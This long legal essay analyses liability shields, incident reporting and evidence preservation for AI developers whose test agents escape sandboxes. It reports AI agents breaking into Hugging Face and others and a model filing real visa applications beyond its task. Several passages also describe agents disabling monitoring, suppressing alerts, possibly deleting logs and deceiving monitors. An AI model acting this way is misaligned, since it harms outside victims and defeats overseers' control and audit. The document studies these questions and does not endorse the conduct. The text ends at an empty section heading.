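Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect developers from liability when their models contribute to "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

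The federal RISE Act deals with ordinary professional mistakes, such as a wrong dose in a doctor's AI-assisted treatment plan. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in the U.S. Senate in June 2025 as *S. 2081*. A developer would have to publish a model card describing how it trained and tested the product and where the product is unreliable, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape the product's behaviour.

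| | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing | Developers of AI products |
| From which claims | Claims over critical harms | Claims over errors a product makes while a professional uses it to serve a client |
| Conditions | Publish a safety protocol and follow it before release; publish a transparency report at release | Publish the model card and specification before deployment, keep them current, and warn professionals of known limits |
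| Exceptions | Harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly | Recklessness, willful misconduct, and harm that results from failing to update the documents within 30 days |
| Who proves an exception | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither bill is law. SB 3444 went back to the state senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)).

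OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring, a few months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls that support a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Critics considered the bill unusually permissive.

Neither bill makes an exception for gross negligence. If OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July had caused a $2 billion disaster, and a jury had found gross negligence but not recklessness, OpenAI would have kept its protection under a law like SB 3444, provided it had met the other conditions.

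SB 3444 does not say who has to prove whether a developer was reckless, and that omission could be just as important. Courts usually require a defendant that claims an immunity to prove that it qualifies. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule to local governments in *Van Meter v. Darien Park District* (2003). SB 3444 makes the absence of recklessness part of the immunity itself, so a developer would probably have to prove that it had not been reckless. That would help victims, because the developer holds the records. But a judge could instead treat recklessness as an exception that the victim has to prove.

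The Illinois threshold would also have the odd result that victims could recover less when the damage is greater. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer lets a model escape, and the model destroys other companies' property. The victims can sue for all of the damage if it comes to $900 million, but if it comes to $1.1 billion, they can recover nothing from a developer that meets the conditions. The Future of Life Institute's proposed bill uses almost the same threshold to impose strict liability instead.

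SB 3444 leaves open whether losses from separate break-ins count together towards the $1 billion threshold. If they do, a developer seeking the bill's protection would argue that its model's break-ins caused that much damage in total.

### Would either bill cover a test?

SB 3444's definition of critical harm applies whether or not the developer has released the model. An unreleased agent that escaped from a hacking test and wrecked a power company's systems could cause a critical harm, because it would be acting without human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

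A developer can meet the conditions for protection only if it releases the model, because the transparency report must appear "at the time of the frontier model's release". OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it could not have met this condition for that model.

The bill contains two ways around this problem. The first waives both publication conditions if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. OpenAI would struggle to use this waiver for a prototype it had specially trained for persistence.

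The second provision is more promising for developers. Under it, a company with a similar safety protocol counts as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or signs an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. It does not mention release, so a developer with such an agreement could claim the shield for a prototype.

The developer would not need to publish a plan for containing its tests. The protocol must address risks from the "use and distribution" of models. Its required contents include testing procedures, general cybersecurity practices and the protection of unreleased model files from theft, but not sandboxes or the monitoring of agents under test, so a developer could lose control of an agent without violating its protocol.

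The RISE Act would not have covered the 2026 incidents, because no professional was using the models to serve a client. Irregular might argue that it was a professional serving Anthropic, but the Act also requires the developer to publish the model card before deployment, which a developer is unlikely to do for a prototype. The Act would not block state claims involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use.

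Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the protection covers only violations of the Act, such as unlawful discrimination, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The protection would not prevent a hacked company from suing for negligence.

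### From "liable for what they build" to a safe harbour

In September 2026 the Trump administration opposed any liability exemption for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

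In October the administration put more pressure on developers to report incidents. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models, unable to load a practice form during a test, had found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had formed in late September, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

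The task force changed its approach at a closed meeting on 12 November. It published no liability policy afterwards, and the main account comes from an official who asked not to be named. According to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. They argued that the old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing critical information. Reuters' account, published in The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), is about operators of critical infrastructure. The officials wanted these operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences.

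A written memo followed on 7 December. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting and propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring, including for incidents that companies have no duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). According to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the memo covers people and companies that report a flaw or incident in order to repair damage or prevent more. Companies remain responsible for fixing the problem.

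The memo does not take away anyone's right to sue. A president can tell federal agencies when to seek penalties, but cannot repeal the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or California negligence law by memo. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI, and California could continue its own case. The developers most likely to benefit are those facing a federal regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the task force and attended the November meeting.

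News accounts of the November advice and the December memo mention no exception for gross negligence, willful misconduct or concealment. Agencies may add exceptions when they write their own policies. A company that never reports an incident would get no protection, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether a company would be protected if it waited three months to report, or if it reported the break-in but left out the warnings that came before it.

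Bessent's position and the memo are compatible in principle. He wanted developers to pay for what their products do, and the memo eases the consequences of reporting an incident to the government. The two would conflict if agencies asked Congress to extend the protection to victims' lawsuits.

### Protection for the report, or for the break-in?

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 blocks lawsuits against companies for sharing a "cyber threat indicator", such as a description of an attack method or a security flaw, if they follow the Act's procedures. It also exempts the shared information from public records requests and limits how regulators can use it. A company that reports that its model broke into someone else's system could not be sued for sending the report, but the victim could still sue over the break-in.

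Even legal protection for an incident report is uncertain for AI developers. *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* (Schlangen, 2026) explains that it depends largely on what the report describes and which agency receives it first. Anthropic's model exploited no flaw when it filed the visa applications, so a report of that incident may contain no threat indicator.

Developers may also lose protection by reporting to the wrong agency. In October, federal guidance encouraged them to brief the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency. But the Act generally protects reports to the government only if they are sent through the Department of Homeland Security, and Schlangen notes that the guidance does not explain how to brief the other two agencies without losing that protection. The proposed remedy is for the departments of Homeland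 Security and Justice to add worked examples about AI agents to their existing guidance.

The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to Jeong Seung-pil's report for inews24, the South Korean summary mentioned above. Stan reports that the protections had already lapsed in January, but Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, also gives December as the expiry month. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the Act. The memo would be a weak substitute because it cannot stop a private lawsuit over sharing data.

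### Four older shields

Congress and federal agencies have limited liability before when they wanted companies to do something risky or wanted people to admit mistakes. The four best-known examples are these:

- The **PREP Act** of 2005 covers vaccines, drugs and other products for public health emergencies.
- The **SAFETY Act** of 2002 covers technology that protects against terrorism.
- The **Price-Anderson Act** of 1957 covers nuclear accidents.
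- The **Aviation Safety Reporting System**, which began in 1976, lets pilots and others report safety problems in confidence.

| | PREP Act | SAFETY Act | Price-Anderson Act | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Makers, distributors and people who administer the products | Sellers of technology the government has approved | Reactor operators and their suppliers | Pilots and others who hold aviation licences |
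| From which claims | Nearly all claims over injuries from the products | Claims above a set amount after a terrorist attack, and sometimes all claims | Claims above a total cap for each accident | Fines and licence suspensions, but not lawsuits |
| Conditions | The health secretary has issued a declaration | Government review and insurance | Insurance and payments into a shared pool | A report within ten days, and no recent violation |
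| Exceptions | Death or serious injury from willful misconduct | For the fullest protection, fraud or willful misconduct in the application | None for gross negligence | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents and lack of qualification |
| Who proves an exception | The victim, by clear and convincing evidence | The victim | Not applicable | The person reporting must prove a timely report |

The PREP Act shields companies from liability, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct. The claimant must prove that the company acted for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. Congress specified that this standard is stricter than recklessness, so even a reckless manufacturer can keep its immunity. The immunity also covers injuries connected with clinical testing, which shows that legislators can extend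 such protection to tests if they choose.

In exchange, the injured can apply to a government compensation fund. That fund has paid only a small fraction of claims over COVID-19 products, and applicants normally have one year to file. SB 3444 and the RISE Act would take away claims against the developer without creating even a limited fund like this one.

The SAFETY Act is closer to AI testing in that the government can grant protection to a technology that is still being tested. But it applies only after an act of terrorism, and an AI agent's accidental escape would not normally count as one. The Act's most useful idea for AI is that a company with the fullest protection can lose it if it committed fraud or willful misconduct when giving the government information about its product. A law shielding AI developers could likewise withdraw protection from a developer that hid earlier escapes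 when it applied.

The Price-Anderson Act limits liability for nuclear accidents but also makes sure money is available to pay claims. Each operator must buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they were careful, so victims do not have to prove negligence. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

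If lawmakers adapted this model to AI, they could cap developers' liability in return for insurance and automatic payment to victims. A hacked company would benefit more from that than from SB 3444. The main difficulty would be insuring the risk. Insurers can inspect reactors because they are few and stay in one place, but an AI agent can reach thousands of networks, and there are no decades of accident records for agents from which to set a premium.

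### What pilots' reports show

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but TWA's pilots had no way of knowing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing names before sharing the findings.

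People have since filed more than two million reports, which shows that many professionals will report mistakes to a body they trust. The figure does not show how much of this is due to immunity, because NASA also promises confidentiality and some pilots would report without either. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also does not measure how often dangerous events happen.

In 2001, Denmark's parliament promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported incidents. The country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year under the new law, up from about 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be attributed to immunity alone.

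Both systems mainly collect reports of near misses. An AI equivalent would cover events such as an agent reaching the internet without harming anyone. OpenAI had several such events in May and June, and if it had shared reports of them, Anthropic might have checked its own test machines before July. The American system gives no waiver for accidents, so a developer under a similar AI system would get none for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

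The comparison with pilots also has limits. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. A developer may worry more about lawsuits, customers and investors, and a waiver of federal penalties would do little to ease those worries. NIST could still collect the reports, as NASA does for pilots, since it has no power to fine developers.

### Researchers who test other companies' models

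Researchers outside the companies who look for dangerous behaviour in AI models face a different legal risk. Getting around a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action or suspend accounts over good-faith safety research that follows rules on reporting flaws. It also proposes independent review of disputes over access, because a company may be tempted to treat embarrassing research as bad faith. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

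Existing protection is patchy. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charges over good-faith security research. The research must be designed to avoid harm, and the policy does not cover people who look for flaws to extort money. Like the December memo, the policy guides the government and does not stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI bias and similar problems from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because many of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms rather than the ban. Portugal went further in 2025 and exempted some good-faith security research from criminal punishment.

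None of these protections would help a researcher whose test harmed a third party. A promise from OpenAI binds only OpenAI, so if an academic's hacking agent escaped and broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could still sue the academic and the university. A university laboratory may also have less money for sandboxes than a large developer. Lawmakers who want more outside testing could require developers to provide a secure place for it, which would protect the hospital better than giving the researcher immunity.

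The Justice Department's policy would also do little to protect a developer running its own tests. It protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. OpenAI was measuring its own model, and nobody had asked its agents to check Hugging Face's defences.

### The case for and against

The best argument for a shield is that the government and other companies need to know about incidents early. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the government worries it does not know enough about mounting threats. If every report can become evidence against a company, its lawyers may advise it to record and disclose less. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the times it lost control of agents, which one would expect from a company facing legal action.

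But developers have also disclosed a lot without immunity. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes, though Hugging Face was already investigating and might have exposed them anyway. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence, because neither of the first two victims it reached had noticed anything. These cases don't show that other developers would disclose their incidents, since nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept secret.

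A broader argument for shields is that they can encourage safer behaviour. SB 3444 would give a developer a strong reason to follow its safety protocol, because a breach could make it lose its immunity. But the developer writes the protocol, which needs only a "high-level summary" of most subjects, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. A company could qualify by keeping undemanding promises, and victims of a disaster would then lose their claims.

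*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that the law should instead make companies answer more fully for their systems' conduct. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that developers need immunity. It attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. If so, developers can avoid most of the liability by following those standards. This argument applies very well to Anthropic's open internet connection, but less well to OpenAI's previously unknown software flaws.

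A shield that protects prompt reports from regulatory penalties but leaves victims' claims intact would address the argument about information while burdening outsiders much less. Its exceptions would need careful drafting, because a company deciding whether to report could not predict how a California jury would apply an exception for gross negligence. Deliberate misconduct, false statements and missed deadlines are easier to identify in advance.

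Whether a developer meets a disclosure deadline depends on when the period starts. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days after tracing the attack to its agents and well within the ten-day limit that applies to pilots. If the ten days had started on 26 May, around when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, OpenAI would have been more than six weeks late.

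## What follows if a developer hides or loses the evidence?

After a hacking test goes wrong, the developer holds most of the records that could prove what happened. No general law requires the developer to keep every log from every test, but American courts require a party to preserve relevant evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has complained yet. Lawyers use the term "spoliation" for losing or destroying evidence after that point.

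In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeal court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is probable, not merely possible. A school district's camera system had automatically erased footage relevant to an alleged sexual assault on a student. California law normally excuses the loss of records through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system, but the court held that this excuse ends once a party should expect a lawsuit. A developer that automatically deletes logs after 30 days must therefore stop doing so when it learns that its model has broken into a stranger's server.

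OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence began by 20 July 2026 at the latest, when it and Hugging Face concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. A claimant would struggle to show that it began on 5 July, when responders discovered that agents had taken over the package server, because the only victim they knew of was OpenAI. The date matters because rebuilding the server erased the agents' message board. If OpenAI had no reason to expect a lawsuit when the server was rebuilt, the loss was not spoliation, even if the messages would have been useful evidence.

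### Which records to keep

Transcripts show the commands a model issued, the results it got and usually its written reasoning. Network logs show which outside machines it reached and how much data it copied. Staff messages show what people knew and when, which could decide a claim for punitive damages or a claim under California's hacking statute. The developer should also keep the exact version of the model, along with its instructions, tools and settings, because experts may want to repeat the test and a later version could behave differently.

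If a partner ran the test, the developer should ask the partner to keep its records too. Courts generally treat a party as controlling documents it has a legal right to obtain, so if a contract gives Anthropic access to Irregular's logs, Anthropic could also be responsible for asking Irregular to save them.

Staff messages are easy to lose. In litigation over Google's app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide whether to save chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. He told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for its opponent, Epic Games.

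### Penalties for losing evidence

An adverse inference, like the one in Google's case, lets a jury assume that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this penalty for electronic records only if the party should have kept the record, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it.

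If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable to the developer, or decide the whole case against it, only if the developer intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

Suppose the machine parts wholesaler in the earlier example sues in federal court, and the developer has carelessly let a week of network logs expire. The judge could let the wholesaler tell the jury about the missing logs and make the developer pay for an expert to reconstruct the traffic. If a manager had deleted the logs to keep them from the wholesaler, the judge could order the developer to pay the claim without a trial on fault.

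California judges have similar powers, and section 413 of the state's Evidence Code lets jurors consider a party's willful suppression of evidence. But in *Cedars-Sinai v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that a victim cannot bring a separate claim for damages against a party to the lawsuit for deliberately destroying evidence (the tort of intentional spoliation), at least when the victim discovers the destruction before the case is decided. The case involved a child injured at birth who alleged that the hospital had deliberately destroyed his medical records. The court reasoned that nobody can know what the missing evidence would have proved, that new claims would prolong disputes, and that courts already have other penalties.

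A year later, in *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court*, the court also refused to allow such a tort against someone outside the lawsuit. If a testing partner destroys its logs and the victim has sued only the developer, the victim may have little remedy against the partner for destroying them, which gives victims a reason to sue both.

### When the model deletes the logs

An agent that can take over a server may also be able to erase the record of what it did. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents running inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

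If an agent deletes logs before anyone expects a lawsuit, the developer has not committed spoliation. If the agent deletes them later, a judge applying Rule 37(e) would consider whether the developer took reasonable steps to protect the logs, such as copying them to storage that the agent could not reach. A developer that knows its agents disable monitoring will find it harder to defend leaving those agents in control of the only copy. But even if the agent deleted the logs to conceal its actions, that alone would not show that the developer intended to deprive anyone of evidence, so the judge probably could not impose the harshest penalties.

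AB 316 may not help the victim here. It stops a developer from arguing that AI autonomously caused the victim's harm, but a court may not regard missing evidence as that kind of harm.

The victim may have a better argument from *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw how they died. The law required a lifeguard or a warning sign, and the pool had neither. The California Supreme Court made the motel's owners prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A company harmed by an unmonitored test could argue that the developer should likewise have to disprove causation. The comparison is imperfect because the motel had broken a specific safety law, while no statute clearly requires a developer to watch every hacking test.

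### More time to sue

California generally allows three years to sue for damage to property. A victim that knows about the damage usually cannot get more time just because it does not know who caused it. The state's Supreme Court made a narrow exception in *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris Industries* (1994), a case about an anonymous dossier attacking a Los Angeles councilman. Under that exception, a defendant that deliberately hides its identity may lose the right to rely on the deadline.

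If a model broke into the wholesaler's systems in January 2026, the three-year period for suing would end in January 2029. Suppose the developer traced the attack to its model in March 2026, wiped the logs and denied any involvement, and the wholesaler learned the truth only in June 2029. The wholesaler could probably still sue if it had made reasonable efforts to identify the intruder and acted promptly once it had done so. Silence alone would usually not extend the deadline unless the developer had a duty to speak.

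Concealment can also increase the damages. Section 3294 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages for fraud, which includes hiding an important fact to deprive someone of property or legal rights.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, testified about the company's data security on 4 November 2016 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a 2014 breach. Ten days later, hackers told Sullivan that they had broken into Uber's systems again. They had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including roughly 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

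Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Uber did not tell the FTC. Its new management made the breach public in November 2017, and the company later paid $148 million to settle with the states.

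In October 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the confidentiality agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful.

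The obstruction charge could apply to a manager who hid an AI test incident from a federal agency that was already investigating the company. Misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, would be harder to prove because no human appears to have committed a felony in the break-ins of 2026. The Uber case involved a felony by human hackers.

Section 1519 of the federal criminal code also makes it a crime to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison. In California, section 135 of the Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to destroy or conceal evidence that one knows is about to be produced in a legal proceeding or investigation.

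### When is it lawful to stay silent?

Sullivan did more than stay silent. Failing to announce an incident may not break any law, so a court has to identify what the developer did and what duty it had at the time.

| Conduct | When it is unlawful | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying evidence | Once a lawsuit is foreseeable, or earlier if the aim is to obstruct an investigation | Court sanctions, sometimes prosecution |
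| Failing to report | If a statute, contract or order requires a report | Civil penalty or damages for breach of contract |
| Misleading the public | If a business statement is likely to deceive people | Injunction and civil penalties |
| Withholding privileged material | If the privilege does not apply, or the company ignores an order to produce the material | Order to produce it, then sanctions for refusing |

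Privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A related rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer's email asking a lawyer whether to report an escape may be privileged, but the engineer must still answer questions about the escape under oath. A server log does not become privileged when someone sends it to the legal department.

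Litigants often dispute whether a company can keep an outside investigator's report confidential. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to find the cause. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same investigation for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators. A developer that wants to keep its lawyers' analysis confidential therefore needs to separate it from the technical investigation it would carry out in any case.

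### Do reporting laws cover internal tests?

SB 53 covers the internal use of advanced models, but most accidents in tests fall below its threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
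- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

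SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures hacking, so the exclusion would not clearly cover an agent that used the test to deceive OpenAI's monitors. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

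The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

| | SB 53 | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
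| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The shortest limit in the Code is for critical infrastructure | Immediately after establishing a link to the system, within the limits above |
| Internal tests | Covered if the incident meets the threshold | Unreleased prototypes probably excluded | Generally excluded before release, except tests in real-world conditions |

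The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was probably outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act excludes GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU when it took part in the attack.

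The European reporting duty already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk released since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* states that the relevant European duties begin only in August 2027, but that date applies to general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025.

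Even a compulsory report may not reach the victim. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify a company hacked by its model, and it exempts incident reports from public records requests. The emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential too. The statute has no general requirement to keep test logs. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from documents the law requires it to publish.

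SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer could therefore face a penalty for a false assurance about its tests even if it had no duty to report the accident that showed the assurance was false.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) also concludes that the state must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the threshold to include any unauthorized entry into an outsider's computer would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

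### The attorneys general and OpenAI

In a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve 11 categories of material, including records on the model involved, internal reviews, earlier intrusions and employees' safety concerns. They warned that failing to preserve evidence could lead to sanctions. The letter is not a court order, and OpenAI already had a duty to preserve much of this material. But if anyone deleted it after receiving the letter, a judge would find it easier to conclude that they meant to keep it out of court.

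The Alabama Attorney General followed with *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), a formal demand for documents that requires OpenAI to immediately report any loss of relevant records. For each destroyed document, the company must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. OpenAI may withhold privileged documents, but it must keep the originals and list each one with its date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it.

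The subpoena also demands the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a safety concern about any model test. Those people could be the most useful witnesses to what managers knew, but the demand could discourage others from raising concerns. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the statute.

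California served its own subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. In the complaint, the Attorney General accuses the company of having "thwarted" the investigation, and alleges that it supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly.

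OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. He gave a general denial and did not explain what the company withheld or why.

The allegation is very different from the conduct that led to Sullivan's conviction. An incomplete answer to a subpoena is not destruction of evidence, and the usual remedy is to ask a court to order full disclosure. If OpenAI redacted legal advice and listed what it withheld, it may have acted lawfully. If it withheld ordinary incident logs without a valid objection, a judge could order it to produce them and punish it for contempt if it refused. To prove criminal obstruction, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone lied, destroyed records or acted with a corrupt purpose.

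The gap between 80 incidents and 27 does not prove deception either, because OpenAI may have discovered some incidents later or used a narrower definition in public. The state would have a much better case if OpenAI had presented 27 as the full number while its staff knew of the others.

### Why juries usually don't hear about repairs

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars victims from using safeguards added after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies do not delay repairs. Such repairs are also weak evidence of negligence, because a careful company learns even from accidents it could not reasonably have prevented.

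In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the rule in section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability claims, though the equivalent federal rule does cover product defects.

Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that preceded it. So a claimant could use OpenAI's published account of what its responders saw in June, even if the court excluded the list of new safeguards in the same document.

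Repairs will probably be central to California's nuisance claim. OpenAI would have to present its repairs to the judge to argue that the danger is gone, and the state could then demand the test results and logs that show whether the repairs work.

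## How would liability change what a developer chooses to do?

The prospect of paying damages may change how a developer prepares its next test. Much of the economic analysis of this effect builds on the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who separates two decisions. One is how much care to take each time, such as how well to seal the sandbox. The other is how often to do the risky thing, which he calls the level of activity. In theory, negligence and strict liability lead to the same care but to different levels of activity.

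### Shavell's model

Suppose a developer spends x on care for one test. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The expected cost to society is:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum, which is the same comparison as in Hand's formula. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that strict liability and negligence both lead an injurer to choose x*. Under strict liability, the developer pays for its care and for any harm, so its expected costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, a court requires care of x*. A developer that takes this much care pays x* and owes victims nothing, while one that takes less expects to pay x + p(x)h, which is always more than x*.

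Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how often people do something risky. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a careful motorist who goes for a drive on a whim. Under negligence, he owes nothing if he hits a pedestrian, so he ignores the risk that each extra mile creates. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay. If he drives a taxi, strict liability raises fares and people take fewer rides.

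Under negligence, an injurer who takes proper care keeps driving or testing more until the benefit of one more drive or test falls to x*, the cost of taking proper care each time. Under strict liability, the injurer stops sooner, when that benefit falls to x* + p(x*)h, because the injurer also pays for the expected harm that remains despite proper care, p(x*)h.

### Three ways to run a risky test

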